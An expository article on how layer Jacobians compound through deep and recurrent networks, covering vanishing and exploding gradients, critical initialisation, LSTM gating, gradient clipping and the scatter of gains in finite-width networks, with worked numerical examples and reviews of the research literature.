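# How derivatives grow or shrink through the layers of a deep network, and how this shapes the sensitivity of its output

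## The derivative of a deep network is a product of matrices

A deep neural network computes its output in many successive layers, each of which takes the previous layer's result as its input. The network's derivative describes how the output responds to a small change in the input, and it is a product with one factor per layer. If the factors on the whole shrink a change slightly, the product falls towards zero as layers accumulate, and if they enlarge it slightly, the product grows very large. Training relies on the same product, and there these two problems are called vanishing and exploding gradients. The product also determines how strongly a trained network reacts to small disturbances of its input. People often treat whether training can succeed, how sensitive the output is at a particular input, and how sensitive it could be at worst as a single question, but the answers can differ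 for the same network.

### Layers, weights and training

A layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector) and returns another. In the standard design, it first forms weighted sums of the incoming numbers, then applies a fixed function, the activation function, to each sum separately. Each neuron in the layer produces one of the outgoing numbers. The layer's weights form a table called the weight matrix, with one row per neuron. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Most layers also add a constant, the bias, to each sum. The derivative of a constant is zero, so the formulas below leave out the biases. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) gives a small example with three inputs, two intermediate layers of four and five neurons, and one output, for a total of 47 weights and biases.

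The activation function can't be a straight line, because the whole stack of layers would then reduce to a single straight-line function, as Ye points out. Two common choices are the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The network's derivative depends on the slope of the activation function. ReLU has slope 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones. It has no derivative at exactly zero, where *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of an online textbook, follows the usual convention of taking the slope as 0. The slope of tanh is 1 at a sum of 0, about 0.42 at a sum of 1, and about 0.07 at a sum of 2.

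Training means searching for weights that bring the output close to a desired one. A loss function measures the mismatch as a single number, such as half the squared distance between the two outputs. The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step against its derivative. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained layered networks this way in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. One network, with two intermediate neurons, learned to detect mirror symmetry in a row of six binary inputs after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible inputs.

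### One matrix per layer

Write h₀ for the input and hₗ for the output of layer l. Then each layer computes

hₗ = φ(Wₗ hₗ₋₁),

where Wₗ is the weight matrix and φ the activation function. Now nudge hₗ₋₁ by a small vector δ. The weighted sums change by exactly Wₗδ. The activation function then multiplies the change in each sum by its slope at that sum, an approximation that becomes exact as δ shrinks. Put those slopes on the diagonal of a matrix Dₗ, with zeros everywhere else, and the change in the layer's output is DₗWₗδ. The matrix DₗWₗ is the layer Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of the layer's i-th output with respect to its j-th input.

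The change that leaves one layer is the nudge that enters the next, so the matrices multiply. For three layers the result is

J = D₃W₃ D₂W₂ D₁W₁,

with the first layer on the right because it acts first. This is the chain rule of elementary calculus with matrices in place of numbers, the form in which *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states it. J is the input-output Jacobian. If the last layer has no activation function, as is common, its D simply drops out. Layers in current language models do more than weighted sums and slopes, but the chain rule holds for them too, and *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) multiplies out the layer Jacobians of several, Llama 3.1 8B among them.

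The weights are fixed after training, but the slope at each neuron depends on the sum that reaches it, and that sum depends on the input. J therefore varies with the input.

### A two-layer network worked through

Take two inputs, two neurons with ReLU, and two outputs without an activation function:

```
W₁ = |  1  −2 |        W₂ = |  1   1 |
     |  1   1 |             |  0   3 |
```

At the input (1, 1) the weighted sums in the first layer are 1 − 2 = −1 and 1 + 1 = 2. ReLU turns them into 0 and 2, and the second layer gives the output (2, 6). The slopes are 0 and 1, so D₁ wipes out the first row of W₁ and keeps the second. At (3, 1) the sums are 1 and 4, both slopes are 1, and D₁ changes nothing. Multiplying W₂D₁W₁ in each case gives

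```
at (1, 1):  J = |  1   1 |        at (3, 1):  J = |  2  −1 |
                |  3   3 |                        |  3   3 |
```

The gain of a matrix in a given direction is the length of the output vector divided by the length of the input vector. At (1, 1), adding 0.01 to both inputs moves the output from (2, 6) to (2.02, 6.06). The output changes by a distance of 0.0632 and the input by 0.0141, so the gain is 4.47. Adding 0.01 to the first input and subtracting 0.01 from the second instead leaves the output at exactly (2, 6), because the second neuron's sum does not change and the first neuron's sum rises from −1 to −0.97, where ReLU still returns zero.

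At (3, 1) that second nudge does get through. It takes the output from (5, 12) to (5.03, 12), a gain of 2.12.

Nudges of the same small size in every direction form a circle around the input, which the matrix J turns into an ellipse. The singular values of J are the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes divided by the circle's radius. They are the gains along a particular set of perpendicular input directions, and the largest of them, the spectral norm, is the largest gain in any direction. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, where Jᵀ is the transpose of J (the matrix with rows and columns exchanged). At (3, 1), JᵀJ has rows (13, 7) and (7, 10) and eigenvalues of about 18.66 and 4.34, so the singular values are about 4.32 and 2.08. The direction of greatest gain is roughly (0.78, 0.63).

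| | Input (1, 1) | Input (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes in the first layer | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Singular values of J | 4.47 and 0 | 4.32 and 2.08 |
| Gain along (1, 1) | 4.47 | 4.30 |
| Gain along (1, −1) | 0 | 2.12 |

The two columns differ in only one slope. The spectral norm is nearly the same in both, but the gain along (1, −1) goes from zero to more than two. A single number for a network's gain therefore leaves out both the direction of the input change and the input at which it occurs.

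### The same matrices, forwards and backwards

An input change v travels up through the layers and emerges as Jv. Training needs the opposite journey. Let gₗ stand for the gradient of the loss with respect to hₗ, that is, how much the loss would change for a small change in each output of layer l. The chain rule gives

gₗ₋₁ = Wₗᵀ Dₗ gₗ,

which uses the matrices of the layer Jacobian again, transposed and in reverse order. Repeating the step from the top of the network to the bottom turns the gradient g at the output into Jᵀg at the input. This is backpropagation.

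According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the computation needed to multiply the Jacobians grows with the number of inputs when starting from the input end, and with the number of outputs when starting from the output end. A loss is a single number, so training always starts from the output end. Neither direction requires computing J itself, because a program can carry a single vector through the factors one at a time, as *The Mode of Null-A* (2026) explains.

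A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so if some input change can grow 4.47-fold going forward through the network, some gradient can grow 4.47-fold going backward. The directions that grow or shrink can differ, however. In the example at (1, 1), J maps the input change (1, −1) to zero, whereas Jᵀ maps the loss gradient (3, −1) to zero.

In *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, Caesar (2026) proves that the squared gain of a random vector has exactly the same probability distribution whether the vector is sent forwards or backwards, whatever the width, depth or activation function. The gradient of a real loss is not a random vector, so Caesar also measured it, in 2,000 untrained tanh networks of width 64 with images of handwritten digits as inputs. Ninety-six layers below the output, the median squared length of the gradient was 0.076 of its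 value at the output, compared with 0.078 for a random vector in the same networks. Caesar attributes the agreement to the random weights of the output layer, which are independent of the layers beneath. Training presumably weakens that independence, so the near-equality may not carry over to a trained network, although the equality of the singular values does.

### Where the weight gradient parts from the Jacobian

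Gradient descent changes weights, not inputs, and the derivative with respect to a weight is not an entry of J. Rumelhart and colleagues already had the rule: multiply the backward signal at the neuron by the activation that enters through that weight. For a whole layer,

gradient for Wₗ = (Dₗgₗ) hₗ₋₁ᵀ.

The backward signal gₗ has passed only through the layers above l. Lee, Ajanthan and colleagues (2019), in *A Signal Propagation Perspective for Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, write it as the loss gradient times the Jacobian from layer l to the output. The layers below l affect the gradient of layer l's weights through the activations hₗ₋₁ that they produce, and through the slopes of the activation functions further up, which those activations set.

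In the example, suppose the desired output at (1, 1) is (1, 5). The actual output is (2, 6), so the loss is 1 and its gradient at the output is (1, 1). Multiplying this gradient by the incoming activations (0, 2) gives the gradient for W₂, whose rows are both (0, 2). For W₁, the output gradient first goes back through W₂, which gives (1, 4). Applying the slopes then gives (0, 4), and multiplying by the input (1, 1) gives the gradient for W₁, with rows (0, 0) and (4, 4). The first neuron's weights in W₁ receive no correction from this input because its slope is zero. Neither gradient requires passing the backward signal through W₁, but W₁ still affects the gradient for W₂ because it produced the activations (0, 2).

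Many studies of trainability examine J, usually for the reason given in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks* (2018). If J is well-conditioned, meaning that its singular values are of similar size, the operators that carry errors back to each layer's weights tend to be well-conditioned too. This is not guaranteed, because it also depends on the activations. In Caesar's random tanh networks, the size of the activations fluctuates from layer to layer without drifting, so the weight gradients rise and fall with depth just as the backward signal does.

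### Compounding

With one neuron per layer, each matrix is a single number, the layer's gain. Fifty layers with a gain of 0.9 each have a combined gain of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, while fifty layers with a gain of 1.1 each have a combined gain of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. The gains differ by 0.2 per layer, but the combined gains differ by a factor of more than 20,000. Over five layers, the combined gains would be about 0.59 and 1.61, which differ by a factor of less than 3.

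Matrices compound in the same way, but less regularly, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. *Numerical Stability and Initialization*, another chapter of the online textbook, multiplies a random four-by-four matrix by 100 more of the same kind. In one run, no entry of the starting matrix exceeded 2.4 in absolute value, and the largest entry of the product was about 2.5 × 10²⁵. How fast such a product grows or decays depends on the scale of the random entries, which the network's designer can choose.

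### Weight gradient, sensitivity and worst case

The weight gradient, which determines how training proceeds, depends on the loss, the layers above the weights and the activations below them. Sensitivity at an input depends only on J at that input. The spectral norm of J is a cautious way to summarize this sensitivity in one number, because it measures the largest amplification over all directions.

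Well-sized weight gradients are no evidence that the output is stable, or vice versa, as the small network shows. If the desired output at (1, 1) is (2, 6), the loss and every weight gradient are zero, yet the sensitivity is still 4.47. With the original desired output of (1, 5), multiplying W₁ by ten and dividing W₂ by ten leaves the network's function and its Jacobian at every input unchanged, because scaling ReLU's input by ten scales its output by ten. However, the gradient for W₁ becomes a tenth of what it was, and the gradient for W₂ becomes ten times as large.

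The worst-case sensitivity depends on the whole function. *Random DNN*, a set of lecture slides by Tanner, bounds the change in output by the size of the input change times the largest norm that J reaches. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest factor for which such a bound holds over all inputs. In the example, this constant can be found by hand. The first neuron is on where the first input exceeds twice the second, and the second neuron is on where the inputs add up to more than zero. The lines where the neurons switch divide the plane into four regions, each with a constant Jacobian, and the spectral norms are 4.47, 4.32, 2.24 and 0. The worst case is therefore 4.47, which a measurement at (3, 1) alone could not have shown. A network with 1,000 ReLU neurons can have as many as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such regions, too many to check one by one, and the largest sensitivity found in a sample of inputs is only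 a lower limit on the worst case.

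## Exploding and vanishing gradients

The first analyses of vanishing gradients concerned recurrent networks, where the compounding of gains takes its plainest form. A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a state, a vector that it updates at every step with the same weights. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, write the update as

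xₜ = W φ(xₜ₋₁) + U uₜ + b,

where xₜ is the state after step t, uₜ is the input at that step, W and U are weight matrices and b is the bias. For training, a program treats each time step as a layer and backpropagates through the whole stack, so a sequence of 200 elements gives a network 200 layers deep.

The Jacobian of one step is W Dₜ₋₁, where Dₜ₋₁ holds the slopes at xₜ₋₁ as before. The derivative of a late state with respect to an early one is the product of these Jacobians. The slopes vary from step to step but W does not, so if W stretches a direction at one step, it may well stretch that direction again at the next.

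### When the product must shrink and when it may grow

In *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, which builds on his 1991 diploma thesis, Hochreiter follows the backward signal along every possible path through the neurons. Each path contributes a product of weights and activation-function slopes, with one of each per time step. The logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that was then a standard activation function, has a slope of at most 0.25. If all weights are below 4 in absolute value, each weight-slope pair therefore multiplies to less than one, and every path's contribution decays exponentially. But the number of paths also grows exponentially, so Hochreiter guarantees that their sum decays only when every weight is below 4/n in absolute value, where n is the number of neurons.

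Larger weights do not reliably prevent vanishing gradients, because they push the weighted sums towards the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope falls faster than the weight rises. A higher learning rate does not help either, because it increases the contributions of recent and distant steps by the same factor.

Pascanu and colleagues state the conditions in terms of the matrix W. In a linear network, where φ is the identity, the product is a power of W, so its long-run behavior depends on W's eigenvalues. Distant contributions vanish if the largest eigenvalue is below one in absolute value, and they can explode only if that absolute value exceeds one.

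If φ is nonlinear and its slope never exceeds γ, gradients vanish whenever the largest singular value of W is below 1/γ. The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms, so every step then shrinks the gradient in every direction. Gradients can therefore explode only if the largest singular value is above 1/γ, which is 1 for tanh and 4 for the sigmoid. This condition does not guarantee explosion. A tanh network whose W has a largest singular value of 3 can still have vanishing gradients, for instance because most of its neurons are on the flat parts of the curve.

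A preprint of the same paper, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), stated the nonlinear condition with the largest eigenvalue instead, and a small example shows why that fails:

```
W = | 2  −2 |        W D = | 2  −0.4 |
    | 2  −2 |              | 2  −0.4 |
```

Both eigenvalues of W are zero, and W² is the zero matrix, so in a linear network a state would have no effect on the state two steps later. Suppose instead that the activation function has slope 1 at the first neuron and slope 0.2 at the second. The step Jacobian W D then has an eigenvalue of 1.6, because the saturated second neuron no longer cancels the first. If the slopes stay at these values, the gradient grows by 60% per step. The corrected condition does not wrongly rule out this growth, because the largest singular value of W is 4.

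Pascanu and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for explosion. Applying the same update repeatedly tends to draw the state towards one of several resting points, or attractors, and each attractor's basin is the set of states that end up there. Two states on either side of a boundary between basins can start close together and finish far apart. If a network's state lies on such a boundary, its derivative over many steps is therefore enormous, unless later inputs push the two states back together. Away from the boundary, the same weights can give a derivative near zero.

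### The storage argument

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, argue that vanishing gradients do not result simply from badly chosen weights. They reason that to store one bit, the network must keep its state in one of two regions for as long as the task requires, and they treat each region as the basin of an attractor.

The memory must also survive noise, meaning random inputs or inputs that don't matter to the answer. If the update stretches distances around the current state, the set of states that noise could have produced grows at every step until it extends into the other basin. If the update instead shrinks distances by a factor λ below one, the effect of noise stays bounded. A deviation of size d shrinks to λd, and a new disturbance smaller than (1 − λ)d can't bring it back above d. Reliable storage therefore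 requires a state around which the update shrinks distances.

When each step is a contraction, its Jacobian has a gain of at most λ < 1 in every direction. Over T steps the gain is at most λᵀ, which goes to zero as T grows. The gradient for the weights is a sum over time steps, and the terms from distant steps carry this factor, so recent steps dominate. The gradient therefore barely reflects how a change in the weights would affect an early state, even if that change would have moved the state into the right basin.

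We can calculate the trade-off for a single tanh neuron that feeds its output back to itself with weight w. When w is above one, the neuron has two resting outputs, one positive and one negative, and the sign of its output stores the bit. The update equation gives both the gain at rest and the largest input the neuron can withstand at every step without its output changing sign.

| Recurrent weight | Resting output | Input it withstands at every step | Gain per step | Gain over 20 steps |
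|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | ±0.37 | 0.007 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 1.25 | ±0.71 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Bengio and colleagues trained such a neuron to hold a bit, set by its first three inputs, through the noise that followed. Successful training became rare as the noise grew and, for a starting weight of 1.25 and a noise variance of 0.2, also as the sequences lengthened. Noise of that size can by itself flip a neuron with that weight, so some of the failures may have happened because the neuron lost the bit, not only because the gradients vanished.

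The step from contraction to a vanishing gradient is a theorem. The argument also requires storage of arbitrary duration, which is more than most tasks need. A shorter horizon eases the dilemma but does not remove it. With a weight of 1.05, a seventh of the gradient remains after 20 steps, but almost none of the protection against noise is left.

A vanishing gradient also makes learning slow rather than impossible, and the problem lies in the search method. Simulated annealing, a random search that uses no gradients, solved all three test problems in the 1994 paper, though it took about ten times as much training as the other methods. The networks could therefore represent solutions that gradient descent couldn't find in reasonable time.

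That leaves the claim that resistance to noise requires contraction, which is the weak point. A network can also resist noise by not letting it in. The long short-term memory, or LSTM, of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, is built on this possibility. In simplified form, its memory cell follows

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ,

where gₜ is the new material and iₜ is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current input and its previous outputs. Along the direct path from cₜ₋₁ to cₜ the gain is exactly one, over any number of steps. When the gate is near zero, irrelevant inputs don't reach the cell.

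The LSTM's gates are essential. An earlier design also avoided the vanishing gradient by adding new input to the old value, but Hochreiter objects that later irrelevant inputs disturbed what it had stored. A gain of one does not damp errors that enter the cell, and independent errors accumulate in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. The LSTM therefore depends on training to produce gates that separate relevant inputs from irrelevant ones.

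The LSTM worked well on the tasks of the time. Hochreiter reports a prediction problem in which the network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence. An older gradient method succeeded in up to 78% of trials with a delay of 4 steps and in none with a delay of 10, even after 5 million training sequences. At a delay of 100, the LSTM succeeded every time, after about 5,000 sequences. On a harder variant, it learned to handle a delay of 1,000 steps after 49,000 sequences.

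A milder device is the leaky unit, which keeps a fraction α of its old value at each step. *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (2012) points out that because α is below one, the gradient still vanishes, but more slowly. With α = 0.99, about 37% of the gradient carried through the unit's old value remains after 100 steps, compared with 0.003% for α = 0.9. Neither device rules out explosion, since the gradient can still grow along other paths through the network.

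### The mean squared gain of a random layer

A feedforward network has a different weight matrix in each layer, so the eigenvalues of a single matrix no longer determine whether derivatives grow or shrink. But the weights are random at the start of training, so the average growth or shrinkage is easy to compute. Suppose every layer has N neurons and each weight is an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N. Let z be the weighted sums that enter the activation function, and suppose we add a small vector u to z in one layer.

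The slopes φ′(z) multiply the components of u, and the next weight matrix mixes the results. Since the weights are independent with mean zero, the cross terms average out, and each new sum changes by a mean square of σ_w²/N times the total of φ′(z)²u² over the neurons. There are N new sums, which cancels the division by N. For a nudge in a random direction, the mean squared gain is therefore

χ = σ_w² E[φ′(z)²],

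where E stands for the average over neurons. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, derived this quantity (the Greek letter chi) for wide networks. It is an average, and individual networks and directions scatter around it.

The average slope depends on how large the sums are. In a wide layer, the sums follow a bell curve because each adds up many independent terms. Poole and colleagues found that in tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, the variance of this curve often settles within about four layers. After that, χ is nearly the same in every layer.

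If χ is below one, nearby inputs move closer together with each layer. Poole and colleagues call this the ordered phase, in which a deep enough tanh network maps all inputs to practically the same internal state. If χ is above one, the network is in the chaotic phase, and nearby inputs move apart until little of their similarity remains. For tanh networks without biases, the border between the phases is at σ_w = 1. Random biases raise this threshold because they push all inputs towards a common value and the sums towards the flatter parts of the tanh curve.

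*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) extended the calculation to gradients. Each step back through a layer multiplies the mean squared backward signal by the same χ, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. The derivation incorrectly treats the weights of the backward pass as independent of those of the forward pass. Its predictions still matched the measured rates well in random networks of 240 layers with 300 neurons per layer, except near χ = 1, where the effects of finite width become visible.

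### How deep a network can be trained

In the ordered phase, each layer multiplies the difference between the similarity of two inputs and its final value by χ. This difference falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its initial size over −1/ln χ layers, which is about 9.5 layers for χ = 0.9 and about 100 for χ = 0.99. In the chaotic phase, the similarity settles at a lower value, and a related formula gives the number of layers. This number becomes infinite at χ = 1.

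Schoenholz and colleagues tested whether this distance limits training. They varied the depth from 10 to 300 layers and σ_w² from 1 to 4, and trained the networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. Networks were trainable up to a depth of about six times the predicted distance. This limit did not obviously depend on the data, the length of training or the version of gradient descent. They found the factor of six by experiment and could not explain it.

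The most telling experiment used dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. With dropout, gradients can still keep their size near χ = 1, but two copies of the same input become different because different neurons drop out for each. Similarity between inputs then persists through only a finite number of layers, whatever the setting of the weights. This number accurately predicted which networks could be trained, and even when dropout removed only 1% of the activations, the limit was about 100 layers. Training therefore requires gradients that both have a sensible size and carry information about which input produced them.

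These experiments measured accuracy on the training data in plain fully connected networks. According to *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019), later work extended the analysis to convolutional, recurrent and residual networks and to the LSTM, always for very wide layers with independent random weights. The review describes the result as a necessary condition for trainability.

### ReLU, and gradients that grow harmlessly

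With ReLU, on average half the sums are positive and have slope 1, and the rest have slope 0, so E[φ′(z)²] = 1/2 and χ = σ_w²/2. Setting σ_w² = 2 at initialisation gives χ = 1, the critical case.

| σ_w² | χ | Squared gradient after 100 layers | Size of the gradient after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.9 | × 0.00003 | × 0.005 |
| 2 | 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 2.2 | 1.1 | × 13,800 | × 117 |

A 10% error in the variance of the weights is thus enough to change the derivatives a hundredfold. But "chaotic" doesn't fit the last row. Without biases, multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network by a constant only multiplies its output, so two inputs end up at the same angle to each other whatever σ_w is. The activations also grow by a factor of 117, so a 1% change in one layer remains, on average, about a 1% change 100 layers later. Schoenholz and colleagues exclude ReLU from their theory because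 its activations have no upper bound and need not converge to a fixed size.

Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017) argue in *The exploding gradient problem demystified* that a network shouldn't count as having exploding gradients just because its Jacobians grow exponentially with depth. They take any trainable network, rescale its layers so that the Jacobians grow this way, and correct the step sizes to match. The new network learns exactly as the old one did, so large Jacobians alone can't be what makes training hard.

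As a replacement they propose the gradient scale coefficient. For the part of the network between an earlier layer a and a later layer b it is

GSC = (root-mean-square gain of J) × (length of a's activations) / (length of b's activations),

where J is the Jacobian from a to b and the gain is averaged over random directions. The coefficient measures how large a relative change in the later layer follows from a small relative change in the earlier one. Rescaling the layers changes the Jacobian and the activations in opposite ways, and the coefficient stays the same. In the ReLU network with σ_w² = 2.2 it is about 117 × 1/117, or one.

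The coefficient matters for training because a gradient step is useful only where the loss is nearly linear in the weights. If the loss reacts strongly to small relative changes in a low layer, the relative size of useful steps there must also be small, at most about the inverse of the coefficient. Philipp and colleagues computed the coefficient for seven designs with 50 weight layers. It stayed roughly level for ReLU with σ_w² = 2 and for tanh with σ_w² = 1, and grew exponentially in four designs, three of which contained normalisation layers.

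They then trained 51-layer versions of the four designs on CIFAR10, choosing a separate step size for each layer. The best step sizes mostly respected the predicted bound, and the designs with larger coefficients at the start ended with larger errors. This evidence for the coefficient's importance is limited, because there were only four designs and they differed in other ways too. The separate step sizes strengthen it, however, by removing the simplest other explanation for the errors, that one step size can't suit all layers. A level coefficient doesn't guarantee success either. Philipp and colleagues warn that designs that avoid explosion can squeeze different inputs together, much as the ordered phase does.

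The right measure of sensitivity depends on how the output is used. The absolute gain of 117 is needed when the output feeds into another system with fixed units. The relative measure is better when all that matters is which output is largest, as in classification, because multiplying all outputs by the same positive factor doesn't change which one that is.

### Does tanh make gradients vanish or explode?

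In *Myths about exploding gradients*, an online essay, McGreivy reports that in untrained tanh networks of ten layers, the weight gradients exploded towards the input when he made the starting weights large, and did not vanish when he made them small. These results contradict the common textbook account, which names tanh as a cause of vanishing gradients because its slope never exceeds one and is close to zero for large sums.

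A layer's weight gradient is the backward signal times the incoming activation. In a ReLU network with large weights, the backward signal grows as it moves toward the input, and the activations grow as they move toward the output. Every layer's weight gradient therefore contains about the same number of growth factors. McGreivy found gradients of equal size in all layers, even with starting weights a hundred times too large or too small. The bias gradients, which don't involve the activations, did explode or vanish. Tanh keeps the activations below one, so with large weights nothing offsets the growth of the backward signal.

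The backward signal grows even though large weights flatten most of the slopes. In a wide random layer, the terms in some neurons' sums nearly cancel, which leaves those sums near zero, where the slope is close to one. As σ_w rises, the share of such neurons falls roughly in proportion to 1/σ_w, while the factor multiplying the average squared slope rises as σ_w². As a result, χ grows about in proportion to σ_w, and for tanh without biases it is about 5.5 at σ_w = 10. Hochreiter's warning about large weights concerns a single weight with a fixed activation behind it, where no such cancellation keeps the sum near zero.

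The textbook account still holds for tanh networks with random biases and small weights. The biases keep the activations from shrinking to zero, but χ is below one, so the weight gradients vanish, as they did in the ordered phase of the 240-layer tests. The logistic sigmoid behaves like this over a much wider range of σ_w. Its outputs centre on 0.5, so they do not shrink to zero. By the formula, χ reaches one at a σ_w of about 10, in line with the threshold McGreivy observed.

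| Network at the start of training | Activations, going up | Backward signal, going down | Weight gradients in the low layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU without biases, σ_w² above 2 | grow | grows | as large as higher up |
| tanh without biases, σ_w below 1 | shrink | shrinks | about as large as higher up |
| tanh without biases, σ_w above 1 | settle | grows | explode |
| tanh with biases, χ below 1 | settle | shrinks | vanish |
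| Logistic sigmoid, σ_w below about 10 | settle | shrinks | vanish |

McGreivy also trained ReLU networks without biases on MNIST. Starting weights that were too large slowed learning, and weights that were too small prevented it, although neither upset the balance between layers. When he divided the final outputs by the accumulated scale, the learning curves for all starting weights became identical, so the harm had come entirely from outputs of the wrong size reaching the loss function.

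### Gradient clipping

The usual emergency measure against explosion is gradient clipping. If the gradient g is longer than a chosen threshold, the program replaces it with

g × threshold / length of g

and takes the step as usual. Pascanu and colleagues justify this with a picture of the loss as a landscape. Where gradients explode, they expect a steep wall beside a broad valley, and a full step from the wall would throw the weights far across the valley. A clipped step points the same way but keeps them close by. On MuseData, a collection of polyphonic music, clipping cut the training loss from 8.25 to 6.54 and the loss on new pieces only from 7.11 to 7.00.

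Clipping multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same number. It therefore doesn't change the ratio between gradients in low and high layers, or between contributions from distant and recent time steps, and it doesn't restore contributions that have vanished. Pascanu and colleagues saw this in a task where a recurrent network had to report the order of two symbols that appeared much earlier in its input. Beyond 20 steps, gradient descent failed with or without clipping. It solved the task at up to 200 steps once they added a penalty to the loss that pushed the gain of each step towards one along the direction of the backward signal.

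Gradient clipping limits how far the weights move in one update. It does not change the input-output Jacobian at any given weights, so it does not affect the network's sensitivity to its input there.

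## Average, typical and worst-direction gain

With a critical initialisation, χ equals one, so the mean squared gain stays at one through any number of layers. Such a network can still shrink almost every small change to nearly zero, because a few very large gains are enough to keep the mean at one.

### A product whose mean misleads

Suppose 100 layers each multiply the squared length of a small change by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chance. The factors are independent and average 1, so their product averages 1. But a typical run contains about fifty factors of each kind, and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so the typical product is 0.75⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷. Only about one run in 300 ends above 1. More than half of the mean comes from runs with at least 75 factors of 1.5, which occur about three times in 10 million and give products of 480,000 or more. The average of a thousand simulated runs would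 therefore usually be far below 1.

Taking logarithms turns the product of the layers' gains into a sum. If the terms are independent and there are many of them, the sum is close, in relative terms, to the number of terms times their mean. The Lyapunov exponent is the mean logarithm of the gain per layer. In the example, the logarithm of the squared gain averages (ln 0.5 + ln 1.5)/2 = −0.144 per layer. The exponent is half of that, −0.072, because squaring a gain doubles its logarithm.

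The logarithm of the mean factor, by contrast, is zero. The mean logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the mean unless all factors are equal, because decreasing a factor changes its logarithm more than increasing it by the same amount. Going from 1 to 0.5 lowers the logarithm by 0.69, while going from 1 to 1.5 raises it by only 0.41. If the factors vary little, the gap is about half the variance of their logarithms.

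### Width and the scatter of gradients

How much the gain of a random ReLU layer varies depends on the layer's width n. If the weights are normally distributed with variance 2/n and the input changes by a length of one, the squared gain is the average of n terms, one per neuron. Each term is zero if the neuron is off, which happens half the time, and otherwise twice the square of a standard normal number. Each term therefore has mean 1 and variance 5, so the layer's squared gain has mean 1 and variance 5/n.

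Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, proved what this scatter does to the entries of the input-output Jacobian. The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks whose weights are independent, symmetric around zero and critically scaled. Let Z be any entry of the Jacobian at a fixed input, n₀ the number of inputs, and β the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden layers' widths. Then

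E[Z²] = 1/n₀,

(2/n₀²) e^(β/2) ≤ E[Z⁴] ≤ (6κ/n₀²) e^(6κβ),

where E is the average over random networks and κ is the mean fourth power of the weights divided by their squared variance, taken for the layer where this ratio is largest. For normally distributed weights κ is 3. The mean of Z² doesn't depend on depth at all, but its variance, E[Z⁴] − 1/n₀², grows exponentially in β.

The two bounds are far apart, and Hanin notes that the constant in the upper exponent could be smaller. For normally distributed weights, we can calculate E[Z⁴] exactly from the layer variance above. It is 6/n₀², multiplied by 1 + 5/n for every hidden layer. The table gives n₀² E[Z⁴], which would be 6 in an infinitely wide network.

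| | 50 hidden layers of width 10 | 50 hidden layers of width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5 | 0.05 |
| Hanin's lower bound | 24 | 2.05 |
| Exact value | 3.8 × 10⁹ | 7.7 |
| Hanin's upper bound | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 44 |

For a fixed number of neurons, β is smallest when all layers have the same width. A network with 50 layers of 100 neurons each has a β of 0.5. If half of the layers have 10 neurons and the other half have 190, the total number of neurons is the same, but β is 2.6, and almost all of it comes from the narrow layers.

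If gradient sizes varied only between networks, a designer could draw the weights, look at the gradients and choose a suitable step size. Hanin therefore also bounds the variance among the squared entries within one network, and finds that its average over networks is exponential in β too. The theorem doesn't establish his conclusion that the derivatives in a typical network with a large β differ by orders of magnitude, because a few rare networks can dominate this average. In the narrow example, with ten inputs and ten outputs, the average variance is billions of times the square of the mean squared entry across all networks. Within a single network, the variance among the 100 squared entries can't exceed 99 times the square of their own mean, because they are non-negative. The billions must therefore come from a few networks whose whole Jacobian is huge.

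Hanin also reprints an experiment from joint work with Rolnick, in which β predicted well how many passes through MNIST a network needed to reach 20% accuracy. The experiment can't isolate the gradients as the cause, because in a ReLU network without biases the output equals the Jacobian times the input, so the outputs vary as much as the derivatives do.

Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out the whole distribution of the squared gain in a fixed direction. Its logarithm approximately follows a bell curve with

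mean −V/2 and variance V, where V = 5 × (sum of 1/n over the layers).

The squared gain is therefore close to lognormal, and its mean is one whatever V is. For matrices without ReLU, the 5 becomes a 2. Apart from a small correction in the first layer, the shape of the weights' distribution doesn't matter. The proof uses the fact that, at any one input, the Jacobian of a random ReLU network has the same distribution of singular values as a matrix product in which fair coin flips, independent of the weights, switch the neurons on and off.

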